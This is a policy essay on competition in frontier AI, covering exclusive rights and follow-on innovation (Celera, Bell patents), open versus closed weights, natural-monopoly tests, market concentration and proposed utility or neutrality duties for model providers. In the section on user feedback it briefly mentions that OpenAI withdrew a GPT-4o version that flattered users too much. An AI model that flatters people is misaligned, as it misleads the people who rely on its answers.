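Goldstein and Salib credit the idea that innovation peaks at intermediate levels of competition to the original model of creative destruction, but in that model more market power leads to more research. The idea comes from *Competition and Innovation*, a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, which Chen (2025), in *From Creative Destruction to the Inverted-U*, lists among the main works of their research programme. The 2005 paper explains that fierce competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more, because getting ahead lets them escape it, but makes firms that are far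 behind innovate less, because catching up would earn them little. In data on British firms, innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Those data can't show where today's AI industry is on the curve, so Goldstein and Salib's claim that it is near the top is a reasonable guess.

Their argument supports a short lead but not lasting control. They expect followers to keep catching up because training methods improve and a model slightly worse than the best needs far less computing power. Published research and former employees of the leading labs also help followers catch up. The case for a leader's market power weakens as the leader blocks more of these ways of catching up.

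Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only about 1% as profit. Society gains enormously, but the investors do badly. Investors who expected that outcome would presumably spend less now, but they don't seem discouraged so far. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it spent on computing, even though competitors release new models every few months. A short lead therefore seems to be enough to attract investment for now.

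### The cost to people who build on the result

Most inventions improve on earlier ones. If somebody owns the earlier invention, anyone who wants to build on it needs permission, and the price of that permission adds to the cost of later inventions. Exclusive rights may therefore fund an invention while preventing others from improving on it.

In principle, the owner and the improver can always agree on a licence. Suppose a start-up could spend $20 million to turn Juniper into a tool for reading heart scans, and that the tool would be worth $50 million. The two companies have $30 million to share, so both should want a deal. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examines why such deals can fail:

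- The owner doesn't know the start-up's costs and may ask for too much.
- The start-up has to explain its idea to get a licence, and the owner can then build the tool itself.
- If the start-up negotiates after building the tool, it has already spent the $20 million. The owner can demand almost the full $50 million, because the tool is worthless without a licence.

The last problem is common. Williams cites a study of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries in which only 23% of licensing agreements came before the invention they covered.

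### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Williams measured the effect of exclusive rights on later research by studying the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project started in 1990 and, from 1996, posted its results online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and in 2001 published a draft that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced.

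Celera protected those genes by contract. Anyone who accepted its terms could view the sequences, and academics could use them in non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence to sell anything based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, even though they knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and make them free.

Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

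Some of this gap arose because Celera's genes were less promising on average, not because of its rights over them. The public project had deliberately started with medically important genes, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene up to 2000, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene.

Williams therefore followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became free. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with 635 that it sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would be in, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. Yet scientists knew less about the genes that Celera had controlled for the extra year, and the gap was still there years later. Overall, she estimates that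 Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

Researchers may have switched to other genes rather than given up, in which case the total loss was smaller. Williams also takes Celera's entry into the race as given, but Celera may have entered because it hoped for exclusive rights. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera's entry made the whole genome available two years earlier, that benefit could easily outweigh a 20–30% loss on 6% of the genes.

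### Gene patents

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the genes named in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications. They also used differences in how lenient examiners are, which make approval partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found that patents had no important effect on later innovation on average.

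The form of control may explain the difference. A patent describes the gene in a public document, and its owner has to find and sue infringers. Celera made people accept a contract before seeing its data. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Closed weights are more like Celera's data than like a patent, except that outsiders can't look at them even if they accept the terms.

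### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone service and made more than 90% of its telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that kept Bell in one piece but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to all but a few large companies that already had exchange agreements with it.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations. Until 1954, later inventors cited both groups equally often. Other companies then began citing Bell's patents more, and over the first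 five years their citations were 17% higher than expected, or about 1,000 extra citations.

Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of large, older companies rose by about 6%. Bell had previously charged low royalties, 1–6% of a product's net price, so small companies may have gained as much from avoiding negotiations as from avoiding fees.

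Free patents had no such effect on telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors who were now free to use Bell's inventions had hardly anyone to sell their telephones to.

Bell itself did slightly less research building on the patents. This is weak evidence that AI companies would also reduce their research only slightly, because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a reasonable return on its investment, whatever happened to its patents. The settlement also let Bell charge reasonable royalties on future patents, whereas a law requiring AI companies to publish every new model would affect all their later investment decisions.

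### How much of this applies to model weights

Celera's exclusive rights lasted two years at most, and the damage to research outlasted them. Frontier models often go out of service sooner than that, so even brief secrecy can cover a model's whole commercial life. But models, unlike genes, are replaced by better ones. A start-up that can't adapt Juniper this year may be able to use a stronger model next year, so the delay probably harms it less than it harmed geneticists. Researchers who study how a particular model works are worse off, because that model may no longer be available by then.

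A start-up can also build on a closed model such as Claude through the developer's service at a published price, without negotiating a licence or explaining its idea first. This avoids most of the problems that Williams describes, and is the main reason to expect closed weights to slow innovation less than Celera's contracts did. ICLE similarly notes that closed systems can support a healthy range of products from other companies.

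People who need the weights themselves still have to ask the developer's permission. The developer can also see which uses of its model are popular and start competing with its customers. Anthropic, for example, sells both its own coding agent and model access to companies with rival coding tools.

The Bell case suggests that publishing weights would help least where the developer controls something else that competitors need, such as computing capacity or the phones and office software through which people use AI. A rival with a free copy of Juniper but no way to reach customers would be in much the same position as the telephone makers of 1956.

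Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement gave inventors permission to use ideas they could already read about. Publishing model weights would give them both the permission and the weights, so the effect on later innovation could be larger than 17%. Secrecy leads labs to repeat each other's failed experiments, which may be expensive, since experiments account for much of their spending on computing. Publishing the weights would not fix that, because weights don't record which experiments failed.

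If a publication rule applied only to models sold to customers, a company could also avoid it by keeping its best models for internal use. Outsiders would then lose even paid access to those models.

Competitors can already copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. This shortens the developer's lead and reduces its incentive to invest, but it also spreads those abilities without any change in the law. The more competitors can learn this way in a few months, the less the developer loses by publishing the weights after two years.

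### Experience with open weights

Distillation also works well with open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to improve smaller open models that Alibaba and Meta had published, and released the improved versions. DeepSeek didn't have to train those smaller models from scratch or negotiate with their developers, and anyone else could build on the results.

Open weights can also make it cheaper for others to catch up. Goldstein and Salib note that DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024, while GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible, but DeepSeek published a report on its methods along with the weights, so later developers could start from its results.

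Many businesses choose closed models even when open ones are much cheaper. In 2025, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied a service that offers both kinds. Open models typically performed about 90% as well as closed ones at a small fraction of the price, yet closed models had about 80% of the use. Some customers may care a lot about the last 10%, and others may not want the trouble of switching. Either way, closed weights don't seem to have kept most of these customers from building what they wanted. But the study covers people who use models, so it provides little evidence about research that requires access to the weights.

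AI companies disagree less about open weights than might be expected. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the more than 200 signatories of Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that they increase competition in chips, cloud computing and applications. It defends distillation as a widely used technique but objects to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". It asks governments not to restrict open weights prematurely, but doesn't ask them to require anyone to publish weights.

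The letter gives no figures for start-ups or research, and many of its signatories have a commercial interest in free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. But this interest also weakens the incentive argument, because it gives some companies a reason to pay for models they can't keep to themselves. It has not yet fully replaced exclusive control as an incentive. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models are typically about six months behind the frontier. The companies at the frontier mostly keep their best weights closed.

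### Buying the rights and giving them away

A government could buy a model and publish it, which would preserve the developer's reward and let everyone build on the model. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son pensions in return for the daguerreotype process, an early form of photography, and then made it public. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a general scheme for buying out patents. Williams mentions such buyouts as an alternative to Celera's licences.

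The price would depend on how fast the model loses value. Suppose that Juniper would earn $3 billion in profit over its lifetime. After one year, the government would have to pay about $1 billion if profits fell threefold each year, but only about $230 million if they fell 13-fold. The company would know better than the government which figure was more accurate, and would have an incentive to argue for the higher one.

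Kremer's solution was an auction in which other companies would bid for each patent. The government would use the bids to set the price it paid the inventor. It would make most patents free to use but sell a few, picked at random, to the highest bidder, so that companies had a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth. This would be harder with frontier models, since few companies could afford to bid and they would want to test the model first. The government would also have to be sure that a model was safe to publish before buying it for that purpose.

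## Whether frontier models are a natural monopoly

A company that keeps its weights closed can exclude people from its own model, but it can't stop other companies from training theirs. Dissatisfied customers who can switch to a competitor need less protection from the government. The classical case for regulating water, railways and electricity as utilities is that they are natural monopolies, where competition fails because one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Legal scholars disagree about whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly.

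### The cost test

Let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *Q*. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the quantity that customers want,

*C*(*Q*1 + *Q*2) < *C*(*Q*1) + *C*(*Q*2)

Suppose again that Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If customers want 500 trillion tokens, one company can supply them for $2 billion, half for development and half for running the model. If two companies each develop an equally good model and supply half the tokens, they spend $1.5 billion each, or $3 billion in total.

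If the two companies compete only on price, neither can recover its $1 billion. Eventually one leaves the market and the survivor can raise its price. Breaking up the survivor would only bring back the duplicated cost, so governments have often accepted a single supplier in such industries and regulated its prices and quality.

With costs like these, one company can supply any quantity more cheaply than two, because a second company adds another $1 billion. But the test doesn't measure how large the saving is relative to the total. If customers want 50 times as many tokens, running the models costs $50 billion, and a second company raises the total only from $51 billion to $52 billion. Competition would be worth the extra 2% if it lowered prices or improved the models by more than that.

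A market can also fail the test if a firm's costs rise as it grows. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the world's ping-pong balls. If demand outgrows it, a second firm might build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. This example fits data centres better than weights. A company that opens another data centre can copy its weights there for almost nothing, while a new competitor has to develop a model first. Frontier AI therefore probably meets the strict condition, and the important question is how large the duplicated development costs are compared with the market.

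### The argument for natural monopoly

The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extend the argument to the whole industry, from chips to applications. They make a slightly weaker claim about models, that in many fields only one or a few foundation models (general models that others adapt) are likely to emerge.

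People who argue that frontier models are a natural monopoly start with fixed costs. Training a model takes so much computing power that few companies can pay for it, while each answer afterwards costs relatively little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as a company gains customers, and a newcomer has to spread the cost of training over far fewer answers.

Chips and data are also scarce. When Narechania and Sitaraman were writing, Nvidia sold 80–95% of the chips used for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that produce the smallest chips. Developers could download public text for free but had to pay to clean and label it, and some websites had begun to restrict or charge for access. Other data cost far more. Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, partly to get health data.

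User feedback could then widen an early lead. The first successful product attracts questions from customers, which its developer uses to improve the model. Better answers attract more customers, who supply more data. Competitors may eventually be unable to catch up.

Some companies operate in several layers of the AI industry. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications, so it can use its strength in one layer to gain an advantage in another. Rivals often rent computers from companies like Google, and moving to another cloud provider is expensive. Some businesses say even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open weights to solve this problem, because people who download a model still need chips and cloud computing.

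Only fixed costs and user feedback would let one developer serve the market more cheaply or with better models than several could. Scarce chips and companies that own several layers of the supply chain could keep newcomers out even if the market had room for them. If those are the main obstacles, making the chip and cloud computing markets more open to competition would help more than treating models as a utility.

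### The reply

Goldstein and Salib compare the cost of training with the size of the market. They suggest that OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and around $5 billion to answer users' questions, and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On these figures, a second developer would raise the total cost by 17%, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

That is probably too low, because it counts only the training run. If a rival had to repeat all of OpenAI's research computing, which Denain and Wu put at about $5 billion in 2024, the total would rise by 50%, from $10 billion to $15 billion. But demand is growing quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly token traffic through its service, which gives customers access to many companies' models, rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion in about a year. If running costs grow faster than development costs, the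 duplication will matter less.

Followers also spend less than leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $600 million after six months and about $125 million after two years. A follower can save much more by accepting a slightly worse model. In a 2020 estimate from OpenAI, a model's error was proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so using a tenth of the computing power would raise the error by only about 12% (10^0.05 = 1.12). Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine that the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. A second line would still have duplicated the first, but it would have been cheap to build within a few years.

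Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user feedback still matters much. Developers now improve models largely in practice environments, which don't need data from users. Training on users' preferences can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much. This is a good reply to the argument about feedback, but the use of practice environments partly strengthens the argument about fixed costs, since engineers have to build them and a company with more customers can spread that cost more widely. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again if, for example, models learn an electrician's work by directing people on the job. Coding agents may be a nearer example, because an agent's developer can often see which of its changes programmers keep.

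The rest of their case is about competition between developers. Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had plenty of money and computers, so it looked like the future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Customers also have different tastes. Someone may prefer ChatGPT for mathematics and Claude for code, and pay for both.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the government should do nothing about market power in AI for now. A regulator that set standards for a single approved supplier would have to guess which research would succeed, and even leading experts disagree about that. They also quote a textbook criticism that regulation often outlasts the natural monopoly that justified it. American railways, for instance, lost much of their cost advantage when lorries arrived in the 1920s.

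### The gap between open and closed models

This reply depends on followers staying close to the leaders. The research group Epoch AI collects its measurements of how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimates this gap. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out in June 2026, and was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

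| What the tests covered | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capabilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro only (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| General capabilities (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capabilities, GLM-5.2 only (CAISI) | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
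| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much to show that the performance gap between open and closed models doubled in a year, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it had widened slightly by May. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) also warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched.

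Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In CAISI's results, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%. A model that is only six months behind can therefore be much worse at difficult work.

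The leaders also compete with each other. On Epoch AI's capability index in May 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 159, with differences within the margin of error. The best open model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The close scores of the four leading companies are better evidence against monopoly than the existence of a free model that is several months behind.

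### What the leaders can charge

Falling prices for older abilities don't rule out market power at the frontier. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July 2026 prices per million output tokens that range from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly 12 times as much. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These prices may exaggerate the leaders' power. PitchBook points out that the price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, since a weaker model may need more attempts. Computers are also in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and even a competitive industry charges more when it can't serve everyone.

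The analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models limit what the leading companies can charge, even if open models' market share stays small. In July 2026, the software investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median open frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 and that the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Open models limit prices least for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

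### Market shares

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, report that Anthropic had 40% of businesses' spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%:

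40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

The remaining 4% of the market adds at most 16. Three and a half firms of equal size would give about the same result (10,000 ÷ 2,834 ≈ 3.5).

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission use the index to assess mergers. In their 2023 guidelines, they call a market highly concentrated if it scores more than 1,800, and presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100. If Google and Meta merged their model businesses, for example, the index would rise by 336 (29² − 21² − 8²). The market for models is highly concentrated by this standard and by that of the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500. But the index measures market shares, not costs, so a high score doesn't show that a market is a natural monopoly.

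The shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) disclose this investment in the firm's annual report, *2025*, and explain their method. They surveyed 495 American decision-makers about which models their companies used, weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications, and checked the results against published accounts where they could. Ramzanali and Rajan put this market at $37 billion, but in Menlo's report that figure covers all business spending on generative AI, of which access to models accounted for $12.5 billion.

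Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI first instead, with about 56% of businesses' spending. That share alone would bring the index above 3,100. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm found that a company it had backed was in first place. That doesn't prove either survey wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on one alone. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) measured usage instead of spending and found shares of 32%, 25%, 20%, 9% and 1% for the five companies it listed, which gives an index of at least 2,131. All three surveys show a highly concentrated market by the 2023 standard, but they leave out consumers, among whom ChatGPT has more than 900 million users.

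Concentration can also stay high while customers switch companies. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,693, so the market was probably about as concentrated then as in 2025, even though OpenAI lost nearly half its share in between. The 2025 shares may be out of date, because the market is growing fast. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total.

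Many businesses avoid depending on one supplier. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. Services such as OpenRouter make switching easier. On November 30, 2026, customers there spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

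Switching suppliers may become harder as businesses build agents on one company's platform. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. A business that has to rebuild its agents to change platforms may stay with its supplier long after a competitor has a better model.

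### A lead that keeps changing hands

Suppose four companies take turns having the best model, for three months each. The leader gets 70% of customers' spending and the others get 10% each. Over a year, each company has 25% of the market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, but in any one month the index is 5,200 (70² + 3 × 10²). Ramzanali and Rajan call this a "serial monopoly", and annual market shares can hide it.

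Some think a monopoly on frontier models could harm companies that build applications more than an ordinary monopoly would, because a short advantage can become a lasting one. A hospital that can wait three months for a cheaper model loses little, but a start-up may not survive those months if its competitors can use the best model and it can't.

A serial monopoly, in which one company leads until another overtakes it, isn't a natural monopoly, because four companies keep paying to develop models and stay in business. Regulating the leader's prices, the usual remedy for a monopoly, would also work badly, because another company would probably be ahead by the time a regulator had worked out a fair price. If application companies need protection, rules that apply to all the large developers would suit this market better.

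The lead may also change less often in some kinds of work than in others. Coding is one of the largest uses of AI, and Tully and colleagues write that Anthropic's models had led the coding rankings for almost 18 months by the end of 2025. They estimated Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%, against 21% for OpenAI. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies now receive 70% of business spending on AI coding and that one of them is increasing its lead. Market shares don't show whether this is the feedback effect that Narechania and Sitaraman predicted or whether one company has simply made better coding models several times in a row.

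### AI that speeds up AI research

Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that the lead will keep changing hands if models become better than people at improving models. If capabilities double every year, a company four months ahead of another on the same path has a model about 26% more capable (2^(4/12) = 1.26). If AI does most of the research and capabilities double every two months, the same four-month lead makes its model four times as capable (2^(4/2) = 4). Goldstein and Salib's evidence that followers stay within about six months of the leader would then be much less reassuring.

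The lag could grow or shrink. A leader that used its best model only for its own research would prevent rivals from learning from the model's answers. But its methods could still leak, and rivals would have AI researchers of their own. Computing power might limit the leader, since even very fast AI researchers have to wait for their experiments to run. Such a limit would favour companies that own chips and data centres, in line with Narechania and Sitaraman's argument about layers.

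The cost test is of little use when one company is far enough ahead that no competitor could make its model at any price, because the test compares ways of supplying the same product. The company might not sell the model, and then its market share would not be a measure of its lead. The reason to limit its control would be the power it had gained, rather than the waste of developing the same model twice.

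### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Several measurements could show which side is right:

| Measurement | Would favour Narechania and Sitaraman | Would favour Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag | Grows to more than a year, or stays constant while progress speeds up sharply | Stays at a few months without such a speed-up |
| Cost of a competitive model | Rises faster than revenue, and companies drop out | Falls relative to revenue |
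| New competitors | Only companies that already own chips or data centres succeed | Independent start-ups reach the frontier |
| User data | Companies with more users improve faster, even with similar computing power | Number of users makes little difference |
| Prices | Stay high after competitors match a model | Fall soon after competitors match it |
| Customers | Stay with one supplier even when another is better | Use several suppliers and move between them |

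Most of the current evidence on prices, customers and how far followers lag behind the leaders favours Goldstein and Salib, though coding may be an exception. The evidence on new competitors is mixed. According to Patience, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier in October 2026, but Meta is a very rich company with its own data centres, so its success shows little about a start-up's chances.

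Competition among frontier models has therefore not failed in the way the classical case for utility regulation requires, even though one company could probably supply the market at a lower total cost. Goldstein and Salib fear that early regulation would slow innovation, while Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI companies to use any delay to become too powerful to regulate. Congress could reduce both risks by passing a law now with price controls that would take effect only if measurements like these showed that competition had failed.

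## Utility-style duties: access, neutrality and price

Even in a competitive market, a customer can depend heavily on one company. A start-up that built its product around one model may lose access at a few days' notice, and if switching takes two months, similar models from three other companies are little help. Utility law deals with such dependence by giving a business duties towards its customers while letting it keep its property and profits. An AI company under these duties would still own its weights, and nobody else would get a copy.

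### What made a business a public utility

Most people associate public utilities with electricity and water, but American law has applied the same principles much more widely. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, lists railways, telegraphs, airlines and banks, as well as wharves, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. There was no fixed test for which businesses belonged. Lawmakers reasoned by analogy, looking for a family resemblance to businesses they already regulated. Sitaraman finds that most of them shared these features:

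- Other activities depended on them, as farming depended on railways.
- They sold services rather than goods. A customer can't resell a service, which gives the provider more power.
- Something limited competition, such as a natural monopoly or oligopoly, high switching costs, or a network that became more valuable as more people joined.

A business could be regulated as a utility without being a monopoly. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a limit on what Chicago's grain elevators could charge, although nine firms controlled them. The firms agreed on prices with each other, and grain going through Chicago had to pass through their buildings. The firms kept ownership of their elevators, but the Court held that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control.

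The lack of a natural monopoly in frontier models therefore doesn't rule out utility duties. Closed models fit Sitaraman's description fairly well, since other companies build on them, can't store or resell the service, and have only about four leading suppliers. Open models fit it less well, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep them and choose who runs them. Dependence also varies among customers, from coding tools that can't work without a model to bakeries that can.

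### Serving customers and keeping the service going

A duty to serve forbids a business from turning away customers who will pay the usual price and follow reasonable rules. English courts have imposed such a duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, as Ramzanali and Rajan note. A model provider with this duty would have to publish its conditions for access and give a reason for each refusal. The duty traditionally covers only what a business offers to the public, so Anthropic, for example, could still reserve Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. However, it might have to vet all applicants by the same criteria.

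Continuity of service protects customers who already depend on a provider. An American telephone company generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission to end a service. A similar rule for AI would be expensive, because every old model in service takes up computers that could run a newer one. A minimum notice period would cost less. Anthropic already promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, but a hospital that needs six months to test a replacement would want longer.

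### Published and regulated prices

The mildest form of price regulation requires companies to publish their prices. Railways and telephone companies had to file price lists, called tariffs, and charge every customer the listed prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal pricing essential to equal access, because a provider could otherwise admit a competitor and then charge it more than it could afford. AI companies already publish standard prices but negotiate private discounts with large customers.

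Publishing those discounts could raise prices in a market with few sellers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, hoping to increase competition. Within a year prices had risen by 15–20%, probably because each company could see when a competitor was undercutting it. A safer rule would require AI companies to report their discounts confidentially to a regulator.

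A regulator can also set the price itself. The usual method starts with the revenue that the company needs:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × investment not yet recovered)

Suppose that Juniper has the same costs as before ($1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run), that customers buy 500 trillion tokens a year, and that the regulator allows a 10% return. If the regulator spreads the $1 billion over twenty years, as it might for a power station, the first year's price is $2.30 per million tokens, but Juniper will be obsolete long before the company recovers its money. If the company may recover the full amount in one year, the price is $4.20. If it may also recover $4 billion that it spent on failed experiments and unreleased models, the price is $13. The regulator's accounting decisions would affect the price more than anything the company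 did to control its costs.

This is the main reason to think that price regulation suits stable services better than AI. The method also gives a company a reason to buy more equipment than it needs if its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962. A price cap that falls every year avoids this problem, but if the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the cap would have to fall by about 92% a year. Even a small error in that forecast would leave the cap too high to restrain prices or too low for the company to cover its costs. Supporters of utility duties can accept these objections because most of the duties don't require anyone to set a price.

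### Separation and interoperability

Structural separation forbids a firm from owning businesses at two connected layers of an industry. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry most goods that they had produced themselves, so they could not favor their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman like such rules because they are easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check what a company owns rather than monitor how it treats each customer. They would apply structural separation mainly to cloud computing, so that a company renting out computers could not also sell models or applications.

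Separating models from applications would be much more disruptive. OpenAI would have to sell either ChatGPT or its models, and Anthropic could not offer its own coding agent. Subscriptions to such products help pay for training, and developers learn from the products what their models do badly. The case for separation would be stronger if milder rules failed to stop companies from favouring their own products.

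Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. Telephone companies, for instance, must let customers take their numbers to a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that AI providers could share an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program uses another. An application that runs on an OpenAI model could then switch to one from Google with little new code. Many providers already accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the code is often easy to change, but a customer such as a hospital still has to rewrite its prompts and check the new model's answers.

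### The neutrality proposal

A neutrality duty lets a company own both a model and applications, but forbids it from unreasonably favouring its own products or some customers. Ramzanali and Rajan propose one for every provider that sells access to its models. They expect it to help innovation in applications, which many new companies make. About half the companies in two recent groups at the start-up investor Y Combinator were building AI applications.

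Ramzanali and Rajan are concerned about conflicts of interest when a supplier competes with its customers or owns shares in some of them. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI would profit if Harvey got faster answers than other legal start-ups, and they find no law against giving Harvey that advantage.

Their sample statute begins with a general rule against "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, with wording based on the Communications Act of 1934. The rule covers price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions. It applies to a provider's own products and partners, and to companies that have invested in the provider or in which the provider has invested. The statute also forbids providers to:

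- bundle a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- favour affiliated companies when computing capacity is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use confidential information about a customer's application to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. They could still charge more for faster service, provided the tiers were not unreasonably discriminatory. They would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or on a government sanctions list.

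One clause in the draft is meant to let providers refuse attackers and fraudsters, but it states only that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". That frees providers from a duty to stop attackers without permitting them to refuse attackers service. A court would probably consider such refusals reasonable anyway, but Congress should explicitly permit them.

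The definition of a foundation model is also so broad that it could cover a spam filter. There is no minimum size for a provider, so a start-up with two customers would have the same duties as OpenAI. By contrast, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an earlier bill on large technology platforms, would have required two federal agencies to designate each platform before the rules applied to it. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an industry-wide rule because it would avoid designation. A revenue threshold would also avoid it, and would exempt small companies.

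### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf makes a coding agent that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. By April 2025 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million. OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported that they had agreed on a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it would end Windsurf's direct access to some Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors.

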